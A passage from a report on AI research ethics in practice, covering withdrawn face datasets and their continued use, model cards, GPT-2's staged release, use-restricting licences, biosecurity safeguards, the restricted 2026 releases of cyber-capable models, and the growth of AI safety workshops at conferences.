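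Deng and colleagues also heard about researchers who noticed a risk but kept quiet or met resistance. A junior researcher working on a face-swapping algorithm had thought about how people under 18 might misuse it, but did not want to be "a buzz killer" in front of an excited manager. Another researcher's team felt uncomfortable about releasing a computer vision algorithm that treated gender as binary, but a product manager pressed them to release it quickly. An impact statement might have given either researcher an occasion to raise the problem, but it would not have removed the pressure from their managers.

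The most direct questions about abandoned projects come from outside the conferences. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) asked people who commission, build or monitor AI systems to describe projects that their organisations had dropped and to select the reasons from a list. The 28 usable responses included 12 abandoned systems and five that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned but did not. The most common reasons for abandoning a system were difficulties in development, such as unsuitable data and poor performance.

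Chappidi and Singh found a very different pattern in a public database of AI incidents and controversies, where ethical concerns contributed to 81 of 91 abandoned systems. Most of those systems (85%) were already in use when their owners abandoned them, and the database collects cases because they caused controversy. Anyone who relied on well-known cases would therefore greatly overestimate how often ethics stops a project. Their survey is too small to give a reliable rate, and its respondents were not chosen as conference authors. A survey of conference authors would also need to ask why projects were abandoned, because otherwise any project that failed for technical reasons could be mistaken for an example of restraint.

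The interview guide in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) has suitable questions for such a survey: whether security researchers have ever realised that their research might have adverse impacts, and how they reduced the risk. Conference authors could answer the same questions about their most recent project, and say whether a checklist, a reviewer or something else prompted any change. In the surveys described here, no one asked a random sample of authors at the mainstream venues about this. AI Impacts has shown that reaching them is feasible, at about $50 per response.

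## Withdrawn datasets and documentation

Researchers' use of data is easier to check than what they choose to report about themselves in surveys, because authors usually name the datasets they used to train and test a model. If a dataset's creators withdraw it on ethical grounds, later papers show whether other researchers stopped using it.

### Three withdrawals

In 2016, researchers published DukeMTMC, a dataset of video from cameras on Duke University's campus, to test software that follows many people across several cameras. That year, Microsoft researchers published MS-Celeb-1M, about ten million photographs of supposed celebrities. Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, who study surveillance and face datasets, later investigated who was using such collections. Their report *Duke MTMC* examined over 100 papers that had used the Duke videos, and linked some of them to the Chinese military and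 to companies that supply equipment for monitoring Uighurs. Harvey and LaPlace verified 143 citations from China, nearly half of the worldwide total, and 57 from the United States, according to the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019).

The people in the two datasets had not consented, and many of the "celebrities" were fairly ordinary people. Both datasets disappeared from their official websites in spring 2019. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised and acknowledged that the team had broken the university review board's guidelines. Microsoft said only that "the research challenge is over".

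Tiny Images was a collection of 80 million small pictures, published in 2008. Its creators withdrew it in 2020 after Prabhu and Birhane drew attention to its offensive labels and the lack of consent from the people shown.

Outside critics prompted all three withdrawals, so conferences deserve little credit for them. But conferences could influence whether researchers respected a withdrawal.

### Use after withdrawal

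Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, collected papers that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M or well-known datasets and models derived from them. They recorded which data each paper in a 20% sample had used. They also looked for copies of the data that were still available, including on GitHub.

| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in 2020 papers, in the 20% sample | 73 | 54 |
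| Implied total for 2020 | about 365 | about 270 |
| Copies of the original still online | None found | On two archive sites |
| Derived datasets still online with original images | 2 | 5 |
| GitHub repositories offering models trained on it | None found | 20 |

The implied totals are the sample counts multiplied by five. They are probably too low, because the team could not find every derived dataset or every paper that used one.

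Of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC, 72 were of derived versions. Sixty-three were of DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of pictures cropped from the videos to test whether software can recognise the same pedestrian on another camera. Withdrawing the original dataset did not affect these copies. Peng and colleagues also included a third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, and examined 41 datasets and models derived from the three. Twenty-one enabled a new application that could raise ethical concerns, and seven added labels for attributes such as gender, race or attractiveness.

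Many of these researchers may not have known about the ethical objections. After the withdrawal, the DukeMTMC website returned an error, and the MS-Celeb-1M site contained only filler text. The DukeMTMC apology did not appear on any official page for the dataset. Anyone relying on Microsoft's explanation could reasonably have thought that a competition had ended and the photographs were still fine to use.

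Continued use also doesn't prove that the withdrawals had no effect. Some of the 2020 papers may report experiments from before spring 2019, and many more papers might have used the datasets if they hadn't been withdrawn. A comparison with a similar benchmark that nobody withdrew would help to settle this. Still, publication delays can hardly explain hundreds of uses in a single year. An earlier post by the same team, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data and came out after its removal, many of them at the field's most prestigious conferences.

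These counts stop in 2020, before NeurIPS had written ethics guidelines or a list of deprecated datasets. They show what happened when creators withdrew a dataset and conferences did little to enforce the withdrawal. A similar count for papers since 2023 would test NeurIPS's rules much better.

### A search and a list

Authors were still using all three datasets in NeurIPS submissions in 2021, and Bengio and colleagues list this among that year's common ethical problems. The chairs did not publish how many of these papers their late keyword search found, but they recommended that future chairs run such searches systematically.

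Luccioni and colleagues explain that the following year's list let authors and reviewers look up a dataset's status. Peng and colleagues had recommended something close to this, comparing withdrawn datasets to retracted papers, which other scientists often keep citing. They wanted creators to state clearly that a dataset was withdrawn and why, and they wanted conferences to make authors check a dataset's status.

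With a list of withdrawn datasets, researchers can't claim they didn't know a dataset was withdrawn, provided they know where their data came from. Researchers often describe their data too loosely for anyone to trace its source. None of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues examined had a permanent identifier, and only six of 60 sampled papers gave access information such as a web address. The team could not identify the data behind 42 of 446 citations. Names also change as people modify a dataset. For example, face recognition researchers use a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M called MS1MV2, which a search for the original name could miss.

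Removing old datasets completely would also make it harder to study the systems built with them. Crawford and Paglen have argued that researchers need some access for this purpose, and the NeurIPS Code of Ethics allows for it by exempting audits and criticism.

### A paper that replaced Tiny Images

A 2021 submission shows how researchers come to use a withdrawn dataset and how a reviewer can stop them. *Task-Agnostic Undesirable Feature Deactivation Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, by Park, Song and colleagues, presents a way to train image classifiers. A classifier that has seen camels mostly in deserts may learn to rely on the sand, and then fail to recognise a camel on a road. The method adds unrelated pictures to the training data and pushes the network's response to them towards zero, so that the network relies less on backgrounds and other features that these pictures share with the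 original examples.

The version Park and colleagues submitted used Tiny Images. An ethics reviewer recommended removing the dataset, and they agreed to substitute another. In their reply, which Liu and colleagues quote, they said they had chosen Tiny Images "simply because OAT (published in ICLR 2021) had used it". OAT, the method they were trying to improve on, comes from *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021).

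Comparison with earlier work was a sensible technical reason to use the dataset. Authors who claim to beat an earlier method usually test both on the same data, so each paper that uses a dataset gives the next team a reason to use it. ICLR had published the OAT paper after the creators of Tiny Images withdrew the dataset, which made it look acceptable to others.

As promised, Park and colleagues used unrelated pictures from four other collections in the published version, including photographs of house numbers and of places. Their reply ties the change to the reviewer's request, which makes this one of the clearest cases of ethics review changing a method. But the change was fairly easy, because almost any large set of unrelated pictures would serve the purpose. They may have just deleted the Tiny Images results and kept experiments they had already run. A team whose whole paper was about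 recognising faces in MS-Celeb-1M would have had much more to redo.

The published experiments also still use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard benchmarks that other researchers made by labelling parts of Tiny Images. The objections to Tiny Images hardly apply to CIFAR-10, which contains only animals and vehicles, but CIFAR-100 includes people. Liu and colleagues mention an ethics reviewer who raised concerns about the use of CIFAR-10 in another paper that year, so reviewers evidently disagreed about whether a dataset's withdrawal should extend to datasets made from it.

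Park and colleagues wrote in their impact statement that they expected no negative effect on society, because their method only improves how well a model generalises. The statement did not mention that an ethical objection had changed the paper's data.

### Datasheets and model cards

Researchers have also tried to prevent problems with data by documenting it better. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with specification sheets. In a datasheet, the creators explain why they made the dataset, how they collected it, which uses they advise against and whether the people in it consented. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a trained model's intended uses, test results and limitations.

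Luccioni and colleagues report that ethics reviewers for the 2022 NeurIPS dataset track frequently recommended better datasheets covering consent, privacy and outside oversight of data collection. The conference did not require approval by an institutional review board, because access to such boards varies greatly between countries. Disclosing in a datasheet that nobody had asked for consent would not better protect the people in the dataset.

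The largest count of model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found 74,970 models there in October 2022, of which 32,111 (43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
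|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they had trained a model far more often than they described its limitations. Training sections were also becoming more common, and limitations sections less common.

A filled-in section may still contain little information. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 (85%) used template text from automated tools that build a model and write part of its card. A figure in this text can be useful, but it doesn't mean that the developer thought about energy use. Only 30% of the limitations sections discussed limitations of the data, and 27% discussed limitations of the model.

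*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of a hand-picked sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. That figure is not comparable with the 15% of cards that had an evaluation section in 2022, because the earlier count covered every card on the site and a metric can appear in a card that has no evaluation section. The imbalance in what the cards covered was similar to the one Liang and colleagues found. Nearly all the cards described the model's architecture, about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability, or how far people can understand the model's decisions.

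None of this is strong evidence about conferences, because anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face and the site has its own guidelines for model cards. The most popular models have fuller cards and more often cite a paper. This might reflect academic habits, but their developers may also have had more time and staff.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a model card increases downloads. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team then compared the change in downloads, from the three weeks before to the three weeks after, with the change for 92 similar models. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise for models without a new card. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, with no significant change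 in the comparison group. The team suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the batches were only a week apart, so the holiday fell in the follow-up period for both, and it would have affected the comparison models as well.

Even a clear rise in downloads would show only that documentation attracts users. The employee wrote the cards after other people had built the models, so the experiment could not test whether having to write a card changes how developers build or train models.

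### Labels in influential NeurIPS papers

*Annotation Practices in Societally Impactful Machine Learning Applications* (Lupșa, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, examines conference research more directly. It covers the most cited NeurIPS papers from three overlapping periods, starting in 2010, 2020 and 2023. The 71 papers used 351 datasets. Lupșa chose the top 20 datasets for each period, weighted by the citations of the papers that used them, and checked what the datasets' creators had reported about annotation, the labelling of examples.

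Creators described what the items were for 89% of the datasets, and for 93% they made clear whether people had done the labelling. They wrote much less about the labelling process. Where the question applied, 48% of datasets had no information on annotator training, and 43% had none on how often annotators agreed with one another. Without a measure of agreement, nobody can tell whether the labels are reliable or would have differed with another group of workers.

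Missing information became less common in the later periods, mostly because questions about training annotators did not apply to many of the newer datasets, which had no labels, had machine-produced labels, or reused existing ones. Among the datasets where these questions did apply, Lupșa found no substantial improvement. Access improved more clearly. For the longest period, 45% of the datasets were not public, compared with 10% for the most recent.

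These figures are a weak test of the conference's rules. The NeurIPS authors often used datasets they had not created, and several of the datasets are much older than the rules. ImageNet and CIFAR-10, both from 2009, were still among the top 20 for papers published since 2020. Heavily cited papers are also not typical, and the project lasted only nine weeks.

Lupșa also read 49 of the papers published since 2020. Most had a section on broader impact and discussed effects on people, but the authors often did not mention their data there. They seem to have thought more about the harm that using a model might cause than about the people whose photographs or labour went into making it.

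Researchers organised the work quite differently for one dataset in the sample, OpenAssistant Conversations, published at NeurIPS in 2023. More than 13,000 volunteers wrote and labelled material, reviewed its quality, filtered out harmful content and discussed problems with the organisers on a chat server. Lupșa does not connect this difference with any conference requirement.

### Metadata as a condition of submission

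NeurIPS later made some documentation compulsory. Since 2025, authors who submit a new dataset to its dataset track have had to include a Croissant file, which describes the dataset in a standard format that software can read. The rules in NeurIPS (2026) also require the description to cover limitations, known biases, personal or sensitive information, intended uses and social impact. A program checks that the fields are present and the links work. The organisers reject papers without review if they clearly lack a valid file. This is a much firmer penalty than any attached to the 2020 impact statement.

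The program can detect an empty field but not a false or thoughtless answer, so NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge the content. It tells them to let authors fix small gaps during the rebuttal and to report placeholder text to the area chair. Nearly every new dataset in the track should therefore have a description, and readers will soon learn as little about a dataset's authors from the presence of one as they do from the presence of a compulsory impact statement.

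The requirement could still affect how people collect data, because authors know about it in advance. A team that expects to declare personal information in May might ask for consent in January or leave the information out. The requirement could also discourage people from making new datasets. Dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that the field already undervalues their work, and that having to look after a dataset for years would make it even less attractive. A researcher who wants to avoid the extra work can use an old dataset, for which NeurIPS does not require a new file.

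## How models are released

As with a dataset, anyone can see whether a trained model's developers published it, when, and on what conditions. These decisions are changes of procedure, and the organisers of NeurIPS named more purposeful release as one aim of the Code of Ethics they adopted in 2023. The best-known cautious release took place in 2019, four years before the Code.

### GPT-2, in four steps

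A language model predicts the next word of a text, and by doing so repeatedly it can write whole paragraphs. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. AI researchers usually shared their trained models at the time, but OpenAI published only a much smaller version because it feared malicious use. OpenAI described this as an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

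The size of a model is the number of its parameters or weights, the values that training adjusts. OpenAI eventually published four sizes.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains why OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. The team feared that people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. Larger models write more coherently, so the team wanted to study how people used each size before releasing the next. They also hoped the delay would give researchers time to work on countermeasures, and the public time to become warier of what it read. According to MIT Technology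 Review, OpenAI at first simply withheld the full model and did not adopt the staged release until May 2019.

In the meantime, OpenAI gave four universities and institutes access to the unreleased versions of GPT-2, each after long legal negotiations. They studied how readers respond to generated text, how extremists might use it, how to detect it and what biases it contains. In early results, 72% of one group of readers at Cornell found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had chosen the better samples. Automated detectors were right a little over 90% of the time, but OpenAI thought a usable one would need to reach at least 99.9%.

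Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2. These people seemed to lack the skill to do much with it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The team acknowledges that this method would miss governments and other capable groups, which do not plan in public.

### Replications and critics

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model that month, partly to show that they could.

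A handful of groups building similar systems followed OpenAI's example, at least for a few months, although no mainstream venue had a rule about it yet. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their text generator, GROVER, in stages, and Hugging Face and AI21 Labs held back their larger models.

Many academics disliked the decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote that language researchers reacted mostly negatively, thinking the model was nothing special and suspecting OpenAI of seeking publicity. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, the machine learning researcher Anima Anandkumar told the company "What you are doing is opposite of open", and Mark Riedl, another researcher, complained that OpenAI had prevented replication while making the model seem more impressive than it was. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t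 Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that developers had to consider possible misuse before releasing a model.

The complaint about replication was fair, but it applied mainly to researchers with little money, because well-funded groups could train their own version while a small university team had to wait for OpenAI. Solaiman and colleagues warned that private sharing should not unduly harm researchers with limited computing power. The complaint about hype also has some support, since OpenAI's team thought that press coverage of the announcement had prompted the talk of misuse.

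OpenAI published the full model in November, citing minimal evidence of misuse and many beneficial applications, such as tools that complete programmers' code. It also accepted that secrecy was no longer workable, because a determined group could replicate the model from what was already public. Other developers had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give others one complete staged release to learn from.

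It is hard to learn much from this example, because if nobody misused the smaller versions, the delay may have worked or the model may have been fairly harmless all along. OpenAI published its final report with the full model, so the report could not describe what people did with that version. The team mostly recommended improving coordination, through better ways to weigh risks before publication, simpler agreements for sharing models and more contact between laboratories, because in February OpenAI had not known how soon others would have an equivalent.

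### From closed to open

Irene Solaiman, first author of the GPT-2 report, placed the ways to release a model on a scale from closed to open in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). At the closed end, only the developer can use the model. With hosted access, people send requests to a model on the developer's computers, and the developer can filter the answers or cut off a user. Further along, the developer lets people download the weights, sometimes only after they apply. At the open end, anyone can get the weights, code and training data. A staged release moves a model along this scale over time.

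The most important step is sharing the model's weights, because no one can recall a file that others have copied. A developer may also lose control of the timing. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and someone leaked them after 12 days.

Open release has large benefits, though. Outsiders can test a developer's claims, examine the model for bias and adapt it to purposes the developer would never have funded. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, notes that speakers of languages with too little text to train their own model may benefit if someone can adapt an open multilingual one. The report also warns that if a company decides who gets early access for private testing, testers may worry about losing it when they publish unflattering results, and suggests that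 a neutral board choose the testers instead.

### The search for a publication norm

OpenAI approached the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, academics and civil society groups, about what to publish. The two organisations held a discussion in March 2019 and started a project on publication norms in June. The Partnership's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals.

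The Partnership on AI's white paper recommended that conferences assess whether authors have engaged with the consequences of their work and send risky papers to a separate review. NeurIPS had introduced versions of both measures in 2020, and the white paper cites the NeurIPS impact statement, along with the GPT-2 release, as a pilot. On this point, the Partnership learned at least as much from NeurIPS as NeurIPS did from the Partnership.

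Some of the Partnership's advice was more specific than the conferences' rules. It said that researchers reporting a small improvement could cite an earlier discussion of the risks, while those reporting a breakthrough should write a fuller one. It also said researchers should report how much computing power they used, partly because this shows what a malicious group would need to build something similar. But none of the six recommendations specifies which models to withhold. The Partnership had found no agreement on this among researchers. Some thought consequences were not their responsibility, others felt responsible but did not know what to do, and even those who wanted to prevent harm disagreed about how much openness to give up. So in 2021 there was no settled norm on releasing models for conferences to enforce.

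### Licences that forbid named uses

A developer who publishes a model's weights can still attach conditions. Some licences let anyone download the model but prohibit uses such as harassment, deception or creating malware. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models have such terms. Other prominent model families, including Mistral's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi, have ordinary open-source licences.

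The largest count is in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, by McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025). Of the 1.7 million Hugging Face models they examined, almost 650,000 had a licence. They report that 12.1% had a licence restricting use and 61.5% had an open-source licence. These must be shares of the licensed models, because 61.5% of all the models would be over a million. About 79,000 models therefore had use restrictions, which is less than 5% of the 1.7 million.

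McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing. That is probably true of the number of models, but the share may have fallen. Their earlier study, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024), found that the share rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. If both studies calculated it the same way, it has since dropped by about two fifths. Many of the 79,000 models are also probably adaptations of models like Llama, whose terms the later developers had to keep. If so, far fewer people chose to restrict their models.

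Researchers who publish at the venues of AAAI, a large general AI conference, can use one of these licences, AI Pubs RAIL. It is optional, so authors who don't want to restrict their models can ignore it.

Licences only help if someone enforces them, and McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". A program can detect copied licensed code, but it cannot easily detect whether a company is using a model to deceive people. Large developers might be able to investigate, but a university group usually does not know who is running its model. The team suggest technical marks that would let a developer recognise a model or its output, and a public forum for reporting violations. For now, such a licence mostly serves to inform honest users of the developer's preferences, and perhaps gives the developer a basis for legal action in a flagrant case.

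Supporters of open-source software also object in principle to restrictions on use. They hold that everyone should be free to run a program for any purpose, and even a ban on harassment contradicts that. Their position is easier to defend when the restrictions are nearly unenforceable, because law-abiding users then have to read and interpret the terms while malicious users ignore them.

### Safeguards on biological models

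Biology is a harder test because the possible harm is more serious. Researchers train models to design proteins, drugs and genetic sequences, and people could misuse some of these models to design dangerous pathogens or toxins. A count of 375 biological tools, published in 2025, found safeguards on 3% of them. Epoch AI, a research group, has since collected 1,196 models released after September 2024. It found documented safeguards on 3.2%, and formal risk assessments before release for 2.5%.

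Even the 3.2% overstates how often biologists use safeguards, because the collection includes the leading general-purpose language models. Of these, 95% have safeguards, and they make up more than half of all the models with safeguards. Among the rest of the collection, the share is 1.4%. Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of the data, then checked by hand every safeguard it reported. This check removes false reports but does not find safeguards that the language model missed. Many of the models may also need no safeguard, so the figures do not show how many dangerous models lack one.

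Universities built most of these models. Their developers are therefore closer to the typical conference author than OpenAI's staff are, although many publish in biology journals. Most developers do not restrict access. About 58% of the models have public code for running them, and 23% have public weights. Other researchers use this openness, since 253 of the 1,196 models are adaptations of an existing one. The most common starting point is ESM-2, a family of protein models that is the basis of 58 others.

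A few developers went further and changed their method, leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Epoch AI's percentages imply that about 17 of the specialised biological models had any safeguard, and that about six of those had filtered data. The models with filtered data include Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences from the Arc Institute, and the public version of ESM3, a protein model. Both were trained without certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences. Developers of large language models also filter training data. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports in its *2025 in Review* that it supplied lists of dangerous topics for this filtering, and that the lists were used directly in the design of several leading models.

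When a model's weights are public, someone with suitable data can undo filtering by training the model further. But filtering raises the skill and effort needed to get the missing ability, and unlike a licence, it doesn't depend on the user's honesty.

Epoch AI also restricted its own release, though no conference asked it to. It published the database without the information on safeguards, which researchers with a legitimate interest can request.

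### Telling those affected before publishing

Under an older norm in computer security, researchers who find a dangerous flaw warn the product's maker privately and allow time for a repair before they publish. OpenAI borrowed the norm's term "responsible disclosure" in 2019, but the comparison was loose, because no one could fix the public's willingness to believe a fake article the way a company can fix its software in a few weeks or months.

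The norm of notifying the affected company suits research on attacks against AI systems much better, and conferences have promoted it there through the NeurIPS flags of 2021 and ACL's advice of 2024. This request is more definite than most in ethics review, because authors either contacted the company or did not, and they can show the message. They can also still comply after submission, so a conference can plausibly change what they do, though the norm it is promoting comes from another field.

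AI companies now follow the same practice for flaws that their models discover. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious flaws that an Anthropic model found in widely used software. Anthropic reported examples to the software's maintainers and discussed them publicly after they were fixed. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a text but doesn't reveal its contents. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company knew them when it published the hash.

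### The restricted releases of 2026

Publishing model weights is now routine. The number of models on Hugging Face grew more than twentyfold between October 2022 and the 2025 licence count. AI companies and governments impose the strictest limits, which apply to very few models and findings.

In April 2026, Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to offer it to the general public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before models with similar abilities became common. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure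 from how companies had released their leading models. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction was necessary.

Anthropic later widened access. Since October, eligible security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers, which include newer models. In September, OpenAI similarly announced a broad release of its model Astra but initially limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

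These releases resemble the one in 2019, but the argument for delay is stronger because the partners can use the time to repair specific flaws, which was not possible with fake text. However, the delay helps only while others lack the same ability, and organisations outside the programme have to trust Anthropic's choice of partners. The Stanford report's concern about testers who depend on a company for access also applies here.

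Anthropic treated two sets of cryptographic findings differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, neither of which affected systems in use. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced findings about some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and urged everyone to move to newer encryption standards that do not share the weaknesses.

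The government does more than advise. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, mostly without public explanation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking agency, according to a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and a first look at important results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government should decide who sees such work and when.

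There are still arguments for openness. Cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it, as the joint statement itself points out, so stopping legitimate research could leave weaknesses for others to find. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work instead, because "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that some cryptographers from outside the United States might lose access to their own research. These objections are stronger against a long ban on research than against withholding a method for some months while people replace vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace theirs by mid-2027.

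### The part conferences played

The restrictions of 2026 have little connection to conference rules. Anthropic did not need a program committee's permission to announce Mythos Preview or to withhold it, and its stated reasons concern the model's abilities and the state of the world's software. The December statement describes consultation with the government. The methods come from disclosure practices in computer security and from OpenAI's staged release, which came a year before the first NeurIPS impact statement. Both companies would very probably have done the same if NeurIPS had never adopted an ethics rule.

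Companies' influence on conferences is easier to find than the reverse. OpenAI presented its approach to GPT-2 at a 2019 ICLR workshop, and the Partnership on AI then treated the release and the NeurIPS impact statement as parts of one movement. Conferences may still have affected companies indirectly. NeurIPS helped inspire internal ethics reviews at DeepMind and Microsoft, and reviews like these could delay or restrict a model without outsiders knowing.

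Ordinary conference papers are a better place to look for an effect, since their authors need the conference's approval. One could compare how many NeurIPS papers releasing a model with an obvious potential for misuse restricted access to it before and after the Code of 2023. The comparison might well show little effect, because conferences also give authors a reason to publish everything. The NeurIPS checklist covers reproducibility as well as harm, and the easiest way to satisfy a reviewer that others can reproduce the results is to release the code and the weights.

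## Safety workshops and what the field chooses to study

The rules on statements, review, data and release apply to projects researchers have already chosen. Conferences have also hosted, mainly at workshops, people who wanted the field to choose different projects. A workshop is a meeting of a day or so attached to the main conference, with its own organisers, speakers and short papers. It places no requirements on people who don't attend, so it can affect research only through persuasion, personal contacts and sometimes money.

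### Workshops since 2016

ICML (2016) scheduled 23 workshops in New York that June, including Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. In the call for papers, Jacob Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone can be confident that a system that has worked well will keep working on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and gave self-driving cars and surgical assistants as examples. Two of the six organisers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent machines. The call nevertheless described the subject in the ordinary engineering terms of robustness, adaptation and monitoring.

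The workshop ran again later that year at NeurIPS, then called NIPS, with 29 papers, and at ICML again in 2017. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge was one sponsor of the NIPS edition. It explains on its event page, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, that regular workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give authors somewhere to publish. So at least one sponsor was trying to change the field's agenda well before Hecht and colleagues proposed using peer review for a similar purpose.

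Ethics had its own workshops. At NeurIPS 2018, the *Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI* covered measures of fairness, tools for finding bias, and regulation, including the European data protection law that took effect that year. Its organisers planned it to complement a separate workshop on fairness because they thought the subject needed more than two days.

In 2020 the Partnership on AI co-hosted a NeurIPS workshop about researchers' own responsibilities, including the new impact statement. One question in the workshop's call for participation (2020) was how concern about harm should affect the way researchers develop their agendas. According to Campbell's *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (2021), panel discussions took up most of the day, and the organisers accepted 15 papers. One was Abuhamad and Rheault's survey of authors. Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos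 and Hullman presented another, and published their study of the 2020 statements in 2021. The workshop brought together some of the people who later evaluated the conference's rules. That is useful, but it is not a change in ordinary machine learning research.

The organisers of the 2022 ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS believed it was the first at a leading machine learning conference to discuss existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival) explicitly. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022) announced $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk. An author could compete for the second half with finished work, on robustness for example, by adding a good explanation of why it mattered for humanity's survival. The impact statement was a similar exercise, but authors entered this competition voluntarily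 and had to engage with existing arguments to win.

By 2024 such workshops were common. ICML (2024) hosted one on the next generation of AI safety. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran one on AI agents at NeurIPS and accepted 34 of 51 submissions. It also organised social events at ICML and ICLR for an estimated 200 or more researchers (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #45*, 2024). In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute planned to present ten papers at NeurIPS and co-host a full-day workshop (UK AISI, *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025*, 2025). Just before NeurIPS that year, the research organisation FAR.AI gathered over 300 people for its *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), with talks on deception, sabotage and ways to control AI systems.

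### From workshops to the main programme

Safety also gained a place in the main programmes. NeurIPS already listed it among its subject areas in 2020. AAAI introduced a special track on safe and robust AI in 2023 and one on alignment in 2025. A dedicated track helps authors get suitable reviewers, but it may just collect papers they would otherwise have submitted under another heading.

If workshop papers or their authors later moved into the main tracks, that would be good evidence that workshops mattered. No one seems to have traced this. The organisers of the 2018 ethics workshop told authors that they could submit accepted papers elsewhere, with or without changes (EasyChair 2018), and this is a common arrangement. It should be possible to match workshop papers with later main-track papers, much as Nishi and colleagues matched flagged submissions with their next versions.

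Paper counts give little evidence that the early workshops produced many main-track papers. By one strict count, ten leading conferences accepted 34 papers on AI safety in 2020, only five more than the 29 at the single NIPS workshop in 2016, and 580 in 2024. A few workshops with 30 or 40 papers each could have supplied only a small part of those 580, even if every paper had later reached a main track. The workshops may still have mattered by introducing people to the subject or to each other, which paper counts don't measure.

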